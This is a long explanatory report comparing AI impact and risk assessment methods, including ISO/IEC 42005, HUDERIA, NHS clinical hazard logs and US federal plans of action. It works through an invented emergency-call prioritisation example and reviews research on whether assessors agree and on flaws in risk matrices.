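On security, assessors consider what motives and opportunities the system gives attackers, and the risks from tampering with training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and data breaches. Asking about motives is particularly useful because software tests cannot show how many people will try to attack the system. A system that decides who gets an ambulance may attract few attackers in a rural district, but more in a capital city during a state visit.

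ISO/IEC 42005 also covers safety and security, but its definition of misuse could lead assessors to overlook attacks. The draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as resulting from the predictable behaviour of intended users, which includes a dispatcher who stops reading transcripts but not someone who floods the queue with synthetic voices. The assessor could record that attack as a security harm or leave it to the separate security assessment. Another annex explains how to coordinate the security assessment with the AI assessment.

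Similarly, HUDERIA leaves separate rules on subjects such as medical safety and cybersecurity in force. The Council of Europe allows assessors to cite existing certificates as supporting evidence, but not as a replacement for the HUDERIA analysis. A hospital that buys a surgical robot would therefore still have to consider patients' rights after the robot had passed its safety inspection.

### Consulting the people affected

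Under ISO's approach, the record lists directly affected people separately from other interested parties, and CMS says the standard encourages input from both. HUDERIA goes further by explaining how to consult them. Under its guidance, teams should try to include people who are disproportionately at risk, are particularly vulnerable, or have little influence over the system.

The team also does a "positionality reflection", in which its members consider how their own background limits what they notice. For example, engineers who have always lived in a city with good phone coverage may not think to test the software on a call from a valley where the line keeps dropping.

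Suppose the control room meets a group of deaf residents who call through a relay operator, a person who reads their typed messages aloud. The software might score those calls as calm because the operator's voice is calm. The team would not have listed that risk on its own, and a short test could confirm it. Consultation is less useful for estimating how often the error happens, which requires counting calls. The team also can't identify next year's cardiac patients, so it would have to consult patient groups or families with past experience.

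The Council of Europe wants organisations to report findings publicly where appropriate and to assign responsibility for following up, but it lets the team decide whether to run the engagement stage. That makes sense for a low-risk tool, such as one that sorts office supplies. For a riskier system, a team in a hurry could skip the consultation and still say it had used HUDERIA.

### Flexible guidance and comparable results

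Both methods have to suit very different users. ISO's standard is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whatever its size. HUDERIA must work under many legal systems, for ministries as well as start-ups. A fixed questionnaire would either include hundreds of questions irrelevant to a small charity or omit what matters in a hospital. Canada's government can revise its form when a question proves unhelpful, but dozens of countries would find it much harder to agree on each change.

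Flexibility also helps organisations fit the assessment into their existing work. ISO encourages users to draw on privacy, security and environmental assessments. The Council of Europe designed HUDERIA for use with other frameworks, including the rules under the AI Act.

Both templates let their users decide how to rate risk, so two organisations can follow the same guidance carefully and produce assessments that nobody can compare. A health ministry that receives forty assessments might find ten rated "high risk" and not know whether those ten systems are more dangerous than the rest. ISO's approach should at least produce consistent ratings within one organisation, if every team uses the scales that the organisation has set. HUDERIA does not guarantee that consistency, because it leaves the rating method to the authorities or to the project team responsible for each system. The Council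 of Europe also states that the COBRA resources are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards, so an auditor would find it hard to say that an assessment had fallen short.

Governments could solve part of this problem without abandoning either method. The Council of Europe notes that national law or policy may define the variables in more detail, and users of the ISO standard have to choose a scale anyway. A health ministry could publish one scale for all its hospitals and let each hospital keep the rest of its process.

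### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Standards bodies have quickly adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42005, and a catalogue entry lists identical Danish and American versions. These versions make the guidance easier to obtain, but they do not show how many organisations follow it, and there are no certificates to count. Even for the certifiable management standard, *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

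Ukraine has done the most with HUDERIA. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation led a pilot in 2024–2025 and gave each company a mentor with legal expertise, according to Queen Mary University of London. Participants asked for a basic presentation on human rights, which suggests that software companies may need considerable help before they can rate a risk to the right to a fair trial. It is unclear whether any of the companies published their assessments.

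A second Ukrainian project is for AI and blockchain start-ups. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* calls it the first large-scale national application of HUDERIA. The project's planned outputs are simplified tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with the evaluation.

Elsewhere, most of the activity has been training and discussion. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025) reports that about 90 people attended the first HUDERIA Academy in June 2025. The Council's *HUDERIA Local Authorities* describes an academy for local authorities, planned for November 17–19, 2026, which was to test the method on a local use of AI and train 30 to 40 specialists.

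The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that, at a committee meeting in April, South Korea and Egypt stressed the importance of aligning their national approaches with models such as HUDERIA. Several organisations seeking observer status said they used HUDERIA or drew inspiration from it. These are weaker forms of adoption than completing an assessment, and the report does not record how many organisations had completed one.

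The method is also incomplete. In April, the committee was still revising its guidance on stakeholder engagement and had only a discussion paper on roles and responsibilities. The Council of Europe set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for both. Work on procurement guidelines had begun, but the committee postponed the templates and workflow until the other parts were further along, so for now a control room using HUDERIA has to design its own form.

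## How a single risk is recorded until it is resolved

Two older fields have forms for tracking a risk from discovery to resolution. Organisations that make or use health software in England keep hazard logs, and US federal agencies list the security weaknesses of their computer systems in a *plan of action and milestones*. A good hazard log records why someone judged a risk acceptable, while the federal plan is better for recording who must fix each weakness and by when.

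### England's standards for health software

England has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. (NHS England leads the country's National Health Service, the NHS.)

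*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for a product with every customer, but each customer must assess its own use. If the emergency-call software were on sale in England, the city and rural control rooms would keep separate logs even though they use the same software. The customer's assessment must also consider how severe the harm could be, which the EU's rights assessment does not explicitly require.

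Each organisation appoints a *clinical safety officer*, a clinician trained in software risk. The officer's work may include running workshops to find hazards, reviewing the log and weighing the evidence that risks "have been mitigated or accepted", according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* OMB's independent reviewer needs no such qualification, but the English training typically takes only 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules taken alone.

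### The hazard log, field by field

The fields recorded for each hazard vary a little between organisations. The *Clinical Safety Case Report* for a standard on personal care plans has a typical list: the hazard's name and description, its possible causes, the possible effect on patients, an initial rating, dependencies and assumptions, the proposed mitigation, and a revised rating. The *UK Core Hazard Log*, for a standard on exchanging health data, also refers to supporting evidence and records the status of each action. Its safety officer approves every version.

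Sean White, who wrote the specification for DCB0129, argued in his 2019 thesis, *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, that hazard descriptions rarely capture what could happen to the patient. For example, "incorrect priority score" describes a software fault but not the harm it could cause. Writing "a patient in cardiac arrest waits behind less urgent calls" instead gives someone a harm whose severity they can rate.

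The rating comes from a grid of likelihood and consequence. This is the grid in the *UK Core Hazard Log*:

| Consequence | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

One death is classed as "major" and several as "catastrophic". A risk rated 5 is unacceptable, and the team must eliminate or control a risk rated 4. A 3 is tolerable only when reducing the risk further is impractical, and a 2 when reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. A 1 needs no action. These definitions specify how to respond to each rating, which neither OMB's list nor HUDERIA does.

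The log contains two ratings so that a reader can see what the mitigation achieved, but people disagree about what belongs in the initial rating. NHS England's template has a column for "existing controls", which its guidance describes as measures currently in place that will stay in place. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy that trains safety officers, points out that a new measure is also "currently in place" once it goes live. A literal reader could then count the "collapsed" rule as an existing control and lower the initial rating, and the log would no longer show that the rule had reduced the risk.

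Safehand counts only ordinary practice, professional training and the limits of the product's intended use as existing controls. Any other control counts towards the second rating. This convention seems sensible, but it is only one firm's, and Safehand reports that what organisations put in these columns varies "enormously".

A log also needs to show how its entries have changed. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of rules for suppliers, requires the log to track each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. Under that requirement, US border officials could not have downgraded their identity tool and erased the earlier answers without leaving a record.

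### The safety case report

A log of well-managed hazards does not establish that a system is safe. The manufacturer and the user therefore each write a *clinical safety case report* to argue that the system is acceptably safe.

A team planned one for a real system much like the invented emergency-call software. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, describe an AI tool from the Danish company Corti that listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest. Call handlers miss around 25% of these arrests, and each minute's delay in defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by 10%. The team planned to identify hazards for the Welsh ambulance service and set safety requirements for the whole service. It would then turn those into requirements for the AI and its screen, and test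 the tool in a simulated control room. (The paper is a plan without results, and some of its authors work for Corti.)

The argument is necessary because good test results for the AI may not carry over to the service. In a Danish trial that Sujan and colleagues cite, the software recognised cardiac arrests better than call handlers did, but call handlers did not improve significantly with its help. They may have stopped trusting it after too many false alarms, or already been too good to improve much. A log entry that gave only the software's accuracy would have recorded a mitigation that made no significant difference in the trial.

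Using the system in Wales added a hazard because few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so the developer would have little data to train it on. Sujan and colleagues wanted the developer to argue, with evidence, that the system could handle calls in Welsh.

They also concede that the developer and the regulator usually negotiate what counts as "acceptably safe". A more modest aim for a safety case is to state the remaining risks explicitly, so that anyone who disagrees can identify what they dispute.

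### AI that writes clinical notes

NHS England already applies both standards to AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires a hospital or surgery to complete a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework, and to check that the supplier has met DCB0129. The hazards to consider include missing information, delayed notes, and errors of context, such as recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

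The main control is that a clinician reviews and approves each note. But the guidance lists overreliance as a risk, and a doctor who has approved two hundred correct notes will probably read the next one less carefully. A useful log entry would therefore include a check on these reviews, such as a monthly comparison of fifty approved notes with their transcripts. NHS England wants organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

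Pilots must also meet the standards and can last at most four months, whereas OMB set no maximum length for pilots at American agencies. Checks on suppliers are lighter. They certify themselves for a national registry that opened in January 2026, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete. NHS England has promised to provide example hazard logs and safety cases for these tools during 2026 and 2027. Until it does, each hospital has to draw up its own list of hazards for products that many other hospitals also use.

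### One complete record

The following example record is for the city control room. Its facts, figures and names are invented, but it uses the rating grid above. "Likelihood" here means the chance of at least one such event in a year. The record has to state this period because the grid's definitions don't give one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-07: A patient in cardiac arrest waits behind less urgent calls |
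| Cause | The software scores a collapsed, snoring patient as asleep |
| Existing controls | Dispatchers can read the transcript and overrule the score |
| Initial rating | 7 patients a year, each waiting 3 extra minutes. Very high × major = **5** |
| Mitigation A | Any call containing the word "collapsed" goes to the top of the queue |
| Mitigation B | Any call that mentions snoring or gasping goes straight to a dispatcher |
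| Test evidence | Replay of 1,400 recorded calls about confirmed arrests, covering two years. Ranked too low: 14 with no mitigation, 4 with A, 1 with A and B. Test report T-31, signed September 4, 2026 |
| Residual rating | 0.5 patients a year (plausible range 0.01 to 2.8). Medium × major = **3** |
| Side effects | A caller can jump the queue by saying "collapsed": see H-15 |
| Owner | J. Marsh, head of the control room, who must keep both rules switched on |
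| Safety officer's review | Agrees with the rating. Notes that only 12 of the test calls were in a language other than English |
| Acceptance | "I accept that about one cardiac arrest every two years will wait too long because of this fault. Sending more calls straight to dispatchers would delay other urgent patients." R. Calloway, medical director, September 18, 2026. Expires after one year |
| Reopens if | Two arrests are ranked too low in one calendar year; the provider updates either model; anyone changes rule A or B; an ambulance station closes |
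| Status | Reduced and accepted. Weekly monitoring continues |

With rule A alone, two patients a year on average would still wait too long. The chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 86%, which is "high", so the risk would be rated 4. The director could not have accepted a risk with that rating, so the team had to find a second measure. Cutting the number of patients from seven to two looks like success, and without a scale that ties ratings to decisions, the team might have stopped at rule A.

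The residual figure is uncertain. One error in 1,400 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 errors a year, which would return the rating to 4. The reopening event, two errors in the same year, helps to detect an underestimate. It would happen by chance in about one year in eleven if the true rate is 0.5 errors a year, but in about three years out of four if the rate is 2.8. At the higher rate, the control room would probably learn within a year or two that its estimate was wrong.

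A dispatcher who sends an ambulance late may never hear that the patient's heart had stopped. Someone would therefore have to go through the ambulance crews' records each week, pick out the confirmed cardiac arrests and check how the software had ranked each call. Otherwise the count of arrests ranked too low would stay at zero, and the risk's entry would never be reopened.

The replay also tested the ranking but not the dispatchers. Given the Danish result, a cautious safety officer would ask for a few weeks of live data before treating 0.5 as the real figure.

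### Removed, reduced, transferred, accepted or just closed

Hazard H-07 counts as *reduced* because the two rules make it less likely and the team has a test that shows this. It would count as *removed* only if it could no longer happen, for example if the city stopped using the software for medical calls. Dispatchers would still make their own mistakes, which would need an entry elsewhere.

The director's *acceptance* records who decided to tolerate the remaining danger and why, but it does not make the patients any safer. OMB's M-25-21 requires only a signature.

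A risk is *transferred* when someone else becomes responsible for dealing with it. The software company might write in its instructions that the error rate rises on bad phone lines, and leave the control room to find a remedy. The Royal College of Physicians' *Record standards safety case* (2015) mitigates most of the risks in the standards for patient records or openly passes what remains, with guidance, to the people who will implement the standards. It adds that the guidance should become a requirement for those people. A transfer doesn't itself reduce the danger to the patient, so the sender's entry should stay open until the recipient has a matching one.

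In the survey by Oskrochi and colleagues, 8.7% of the software deployments had a safety case from the manufacturer but none from the organisation using the product. Those organisations had no documented assessment in which to record any hazards the manufacturer passed on.

An entry can also be marked closed without any of this. Suppose Marsh's deputy emails the dispatchers a reminder to read transcripts and changes the status to "closed". The task is complete, but nobody has checked whether dispatchers now read the transcripts. A separate field for evidence makes this easy to spot, because the field is either empty or contains only the email.

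### The federal plan of action and milestones

US federal agencies have a stricter rule for closing a risk. Since 2001, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has had them list security weaknesses in plans that follow a common format. Under OMB's instructions, an agency should report a weakness as completed only after fully resolving it and testing the correction. If the work runs late, the agency keeps the original completion date in the plan and records the change beside it.

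Suppose a security test at the national park's control room finds that fake calls can fill the queue. The plan might contain this invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Thirty synthetic calls can fill the top of the queue |
| Office responsible | Park IT security |
| Resources | $60,000 and two engineers for six weeks |
| Scheduled completion | September 30, 2026 |
| Milestones | Install a filter for suspicious calls by July 31; repeat the test by September 15 |
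| Changes to milestones | Repeat test moved to December 14 because the telephone company delivered the filter late |
| Source | Security test, May 2026 |
| Status | Ongoing |

With this basic format, a reader can see that the work is late, who is late, and what it was supposed to cost. The English fields listed earlier include neither a budget nor a deadline. But the basic format has no fields for likelihood, severity or residual risk, so a reader can't tell whether the delay endangers anyone. Agencies often add their own risk level.

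The plan is one of three main documents that a senior official reads before deciding whether to give a system security authorisation. The others are the security plan, which describes the system's protections, and the assessment report, which records how well they work. The official can approve the park's system with the fake-call weakness still open, provided the risk is acceptable in the meantime. The agency keeps updating the plan after approval.

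Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not require the plan to include a weakness that the official accepts as residual risk. The assessment report still includes it, but someone who reads only the plan could conclude that the agency had fixed it.

### NIST's security controls for AI

Assessors usually find weaknesses by comparing a system with a list of controls, most of them from NIST's general catalogue. If no control on the list deals with a particular attack, the assessor may find nothing wrong, and the plan will have no entry for it. The catalogue has a control for attacks that overload a system, but engineers usually apply it to network traffic, and thirty telephone calls would look normal on a network.

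In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of *overlays*, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls and explaining how to apply them. Four of the five planned overlays are for organisations that use generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents or groups of agents, and the fifth is for AI developers. It is unclear how many NIST has finished. The emergency software would probably need the generative and predictive AI overlays, because it uses a language model to rank calls. In December 2025 NIST also released a preliminary draft profile that applies its cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, defending networks with AI, and resisting attacks that use AI.

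Finished overlays would let assessors record some vague concerns as entries with owners and dates. For example, an assessor could write that the agency had not tested the ranking against planted phrases, and the plan would then need a milestone for that test.

The rule on completion fits AI weaknesses less well. An engineer who patches a faulty web server can show that the old attack fails, but a developer who trains a language model to ignore one misleading phrase has not shown that it will ignore others. An agency that reports honestly might have to keep such a weakness open indefinitely, or record it as reduced and have an official accept the remaining risk.

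### Whether the logs become paperwork

A team can spend time filling in a log without making anything safer. Oskrochi and colleagues describe safety cases that were barely altered from a template, copied whole from another organisation, or not updated after the system changed.

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Among organisations that had the figures, 17.3% of software deployments had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. Ambulance services did somewhat better, at 30.8% and 53.8%, but only a handful answered. All the figures are self-reported, and the organisations disagreed about what to count. Some large trusts reported using three digital products, and others more than a thousand.

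The same researchers later looked for reasons. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, published in August 2026, reports that the organisations had on average about one full-time safety officer each, though this probably overstated the time available because most officers had other duties. One person can't keep an up-to-date log for a hundred products. The researchers also blamed poor understanding of the standards and weak governance, and noted that nobody routinely enforces compliance.

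Past failures are the best argument for doing the work anyway. Oskrochi and colleagues list several faults that went unnoticed, or that nobody acted on, for years:

- A mapping error in software that calculates the risk of heart disease gave wrong results from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people.
- Incompatible systems in the national breast screening programme affected 122,000 women over nine years.
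- An American hospital records system sent doctors' orders to the wrong place, which harmed patients in at least 149 cases.

One NHS organisation told the researchers that it reviewed older systems after a serious incident or when they were developed further. Under that policy, the heart disease error would have gone unnoticed until someone linked a patient's heart attack to a wrong score.

These cases do not prove that a hazard log would have caught the faults. Oskrochi and colleagues did not compare harm in products with and without safety cases, and a team can write "wrong risk score" in a log without testing the mapping. Such an entry would have helped if it had also required a test, such as running a hundred patients with known scores through the software.

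Another weakness is that officials can fail to act on accurate records, as happened in the United States. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for security authorisation that year were running without a valid one, and recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. In 2015 the agency disclosed that intruders had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Authorisation might not have kept the intruders out, but officials could see from the records where the agency had lost track of its risks.

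England is revising its standards. All 11 focus groups held in 2025 wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and they identified AI as one of the main gaps. A public consultation ran from June 29 to September 11, 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. For now, health bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than the requirement Oskrochi and colleagues describe. Recent laws allow future versions to say "must comply" and to bind software suppliers too, and NHS England expects to use those powers.

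The trade publication HTN reports that the consultation also asked whether the standards should include specific cybersecurity requirements. If they did, the city control room would have a clear reason to keep H-15, the risk that a caller jumps the queue by saying "collapsed", in the same log as the risk to the cardiac arrest patient whom the rule protects.

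## Whether different methods and assessors reach the same result

Control room teams can follow any of these methods carefully and still describe the same danger differently. The differences come partly from the methods and partly from the people who apply them.

### One control room under four methods

The rural control room has about 20 cardiac arrests a year. The software ranks 0.6 of them too low, and those patients wait an extra 25 minutes. The table applies different rules to these same facts. In the American column, a federal agency runs the room. Europe has two columns because the software company and the control room each write a document.

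| | OMB's memo | Canada's questionnaire | EU: software company | EU: control room | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an assessment required? | Yes, unless officials decide the score is not a "principal basis" | Probably not, because sending an ambulance is not an administrative decision | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, from December 2027 | No, it is voluntary |
| Safety risks it draws out | Effects of using or not using AI | Harm to health, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible | Malfunctions and foreseeable misuse | Harm to the people this room serves | Failures, misuse, local conditions |
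| Security risks it draws out | Few; most belong in the security authorisation | Whether someone could exploit the system | Tampering, and inputs designed to cause mistakes | None by name | Security harms, unless a separate assessment covers them |
| Rating | None | Points and a level from I to IV, without likelihood | Probability and severity, against the company's own limits | None | Likelihood and magnitude, on the organisation's own scale |
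| Reviewer | A colleague from outside the development team | A qualified expert, from level II upwards | The company itself; an authority may ask for the file | None beforehand; an authority receives the result | Whoever the organisation chooses |
| What the public sees | An inventory entry | Every answer | A database entry | A summary, if a public authority runs the room | Whatever the organisation releases |
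| When it is redone | On the agency's schedule and after significant modifications | On the department's schedule and when functions or scope change | Throughout the system's life | When the facts in it change | Periodically and before major changes |

The record of the missed cardiac arrest would differ between methods. An American agency might describe it in one sentence without rating it. A Canadian control room would probably have no file. The European software company could record a pass because its average error rate across both districts is below its 2% limit, while the control room could describe the 25-minute wait in words. An organisation using the ISO standard might give the hazard its highest rating or a middling one, depending on the scale it chose.

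The flood of fake calls is even easier to leave out of an assessment. Canada's questionnaire has a place to record it but probably doesn't apply here, and the European software company could argue that the weakness is in the telephone line.

Under any of these rules, a careful team can attach a full hazard log to its file. If every team did so, the files would be much more alike, but a team under time pressure will usually write only what the form requires.

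### Classifying systems under the AI Act

People who share a method should find it easiest to agree on classification, because they only have to put a system into a legal category, not estimate how often it fails. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff classified AI systems using a web tool that turned the EU's AI Act into a series of questions. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone.

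Of those 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether another EU law already required an outside check of the product. To answer it, they had to know the scope and procedures of up to 20 laws. In the observed sessions, people also struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently. When answering the tool's questions about banned practices, several participants thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, so they often misclassified it.

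Participants rated access to an expert as very helpful, but only six of the 67 clicked the button for an expert's contact details. Someone who misreads a question without noticing has no reason to ask for help.

Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure agreement between participants. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) did, but for a different task, in which four raters independently sorted 87 requirements from the Act into three types. Their agreement was 0.69 on a scale called *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. For example, if two people each label 80% of systems high-risk, they would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, that is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.5.

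A kappa of 0.69 is fairly good agreement. The raters agreed most about duties to produce documents. They agreed least about which requirements concerned sources of risk specific to AI, a judgement closer to an impact assessor's daily work.

Researchers have also used AI to do the classification. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a language model's classifications matched those of two of the paper's authors for 85% of 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices. The system in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) scored 0.85 out of 1 at recognising high-risk scenarios, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Current models may well do better than the 2024 model, but its 85% match is hard to interpret without knowing how often other experts would have agreed with the two authors.

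Even if assessors agreed perfectly on a system's risk category, most of the assessment would remain to be done. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the EU set its risk levels by assessing risk in the abstract, and that providers and deployers must still assess and quantify the risks of actual systems. The city and rural control rooms are both in the high-risk category, but that category does not account for the 25-minute wait.

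### Rating the same threat or safeguard

The best result for a shared rating method comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents. After one rater had scored the severity of the threats, eight other people from universities and industry practised on two examples and then scored 15 threats each. They answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity band such as "high" or "medium" themselves, and the researchers calculated the band from their answers. The calculated band matched the first rater's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

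The study's conditions made agreement easier. The researchers supplied the list of threats and specified the architecture for each one, so nobody could overlook a threat or imagine a different system. The raters also scored severity and did not have to estimate how many attackers would try. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that narrow questions and a little practice can produce consistent severity ratings when everyone works from the same description.

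Agreement was weaker when assessors had to judge whether a safeguard existed. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 cases and were within one point of each other in 29. Most disputes concerned controls that were described in a document but left nothing to inspect. For example, a developer might write that the team scans its code for vulnerabilities, but the code repository contains no automatic check that enforces this. Under the framework, assessors should not count weak evidence as proof of a control. The same rule would have settled how to treat the IRS's undocumented data checks.

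A one-point difference in a rating can matter a lot if the rating triggers a decision. *AgentStripes* (2026) describes a method that assigns AI agents a maturity level based on ratings of many separate capabilities. Some capabilities are gates that an agent must pass to reach a level. Two panels of judges rated the same 22 software repositories using different evidence files. Their individual ratings agreed well, but the final levels matched for only 11 repositories, which was no better than chance.

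The gates explain much of this, because the panels often disagreed about whether their file contained enough evidence to assess a gate, and a single gate can change the level. Two control rooms could have the same problem if one asked the provider for test results by district and the other relied on the brochure. Even if they used the same form and agreed on nearly every line, only the first would find the error rate that should stop the software from going live.

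Assessors sometimes disagree because they hold different views, not because they lack evidence. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on three experts who rated an AI's answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the answers with the highest stakes. They held different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress, so when one gave a high score, the others tended to give a low one. More training on the rating form would probably not have changed this. Averaging their three scores would have produced a moderate rating that none of them agreed with.

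### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a safety engineering test more demanding than any of these AI studies. It compares seven European teams' complete risk analyses of the same ammonia storage plant, carried out between 1998 and 2001. The teams, which included regulators, consultants and researchers, received the same documents, could visit the site and question its staff, and agreed on some common assumptions.

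All the teams found the most important hazards, but their estimates of how often accidents would happen differed by up to four orders of magnitude. Estimates for the rupture of a ten-inch pipe ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years.

These two teams used the same basic rate for mechanical failures, which was one per ten million metres of pipe a year. The team with the lowest estimate counted 100 metres of pipe and assumed that it was in use for 20 hours a year:

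0.0000001 × 100 × (20 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 0.00000002 ruptures a year

The other team counted only 10 metres of pipe, but it assumed 8,000 hours of use and included damage from outside impacts, which made up most of its estimate. Both teams' arithmetic was correct, but they were estimating different things for the same pipe. A line of instructions on how many hours to assume and which causes to include could have removed much of the gap between their estimates.

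The ranking was much more stable than the numbers. The six teams that used probabilities all agreed on the least likely accident and nearly agreed on the most likely ones. The seventh team counted the barriers that would have to fail before each accident, and its ranking was completely different. Lauridsen and colleagues also found that several teams redefined their categories for each project, so a "likely event" in one report might not be likely in another.

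The result is useful for AI because a ranking is often enough to decide which problem to fix first. Deciding whether a system is safe to use also requires knowing how often the problem is likely to occur. If two control rooms agree that missed cardiac arrests are their biggest problem, but one estimates a case every two years and the other one every two thousand years, they will probably make opposite decisions about using the system.

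Results agreed more closely in a later exercise in the Netherlands. *Benchmark risk analysis models* compared five sets of Dutch tools on a hypothetical plant and found that most results were within one order of magnitude of each other. Results differed most where the calculation method was less established. According to the report, further improvement was doubtful unless the law required analysts to follow the national handbooks. The two exercises are not fully comparable, though, because a hypothetical plant is easier to describe completely than a real one.

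### Agreement and accuracy

Assessors who agree can all be wrong. Hospitals often use *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which a team lists the ways a procedure can go wrong and scores each one. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared such scores for two antibiotics with the hospital trust's incident reports and found no significant correlation. The teams had also left out missed doses, the failures that staff reported most often.

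Incident reports are an imperfect measure because staff don't report everything. But it is hard to excuse the teams for overlooking the missed doses, which they could have found in the trust's own database. An assessor of emergency-call software could similarly review last year's complaints and late ambulances before holding a workshop to think of new hazards.

Clearer descriptions of failures can make assessors' scores more consistent. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists from several institutions scored possible failures in radiotherapy. Their scores varied less after a meeting at which they rewrote the failures as concrete scenarios, though this may be partly due to the discussion itself.

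### The arithmetic of risk matrices

Many organisations rate risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid that combines likelihood and severity, like the one in England's hazard logs. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such a grid can rank risks in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1. An assessor divides each scale into three equal bands, with boundaries at about 0.33 and 0.67. The assessor then scores the bands 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies the likelihood score by the severity score.

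| | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.32 | 0.66 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.32 × 0.66 = 0.21 |
| Risk B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.12 |

Risk B gets twice the score of risk A, although its expected harm is only a little over half as large. This happens because 0.32 and 0.34 fall in different bands, while 0.34 and 0.66 fall in the same band. An official who cares more about severe harms than about averages has even more reason to object to this ranking, because A is also the more severe risk.

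The same grid hides large differences. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.66 each has an expected harm of 0.44, nearly four times that of risk B, but it also scores 4. Cox calls this "range compression". The grid in England's hazard logs has the same problem. If likelihood means the chance of at least one case in a year, a control room that cut missed cardiac arrests from seventy a year to seven would still get the maximum rating of 5.

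According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. The results are worst when frequent problems tend to be mild and severe ones rare, which is a common pattern. Take a simpler grid with one boundary at 0.5 on each scale. A risk is "low" if it is below 0.5 on both scales and "medium" if it is above 0.5 on one. Now suppose that every risk an agency faces has a likelihood and severity that add up to 0.75:

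- Likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 give a "low" rating and an expected harm of 0.14.
- Likelihood 0.10 and severity 0.65 give a "medium" rating and an expected harm of 0.065.

Every "medium" risk on that line has a smaller expected harm than every "low" one, so the agency would do better by choosing at random. Cox therefore says matrices can be "worse than useless" in such cases.

Risk matrices remain popular. JPT's *Risk management* describes a review that found 30 petroleum industry papers since 2000 demonstrating a risk matrix and promoting it as best practice. Their appeal is understandable, since a ward manager can use a matrix in an afternoon and it can specify what to do about each rating.

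Experts disagree about whether to keep risk matrices. Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements built into the grid. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. The ammonia exercise weakens Krisper's case somewhat, because full calculations avoid errors at the boundaries but do not make analysts agree on the inputs. It is probably sensible for a small organisation to keep the grid and write the estimated numbers beside each rating, so that a reader can see that risk A is larger than risk B.

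### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight estimate the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to general-purpose AI and provides a spreadsheet to guide the assessor.

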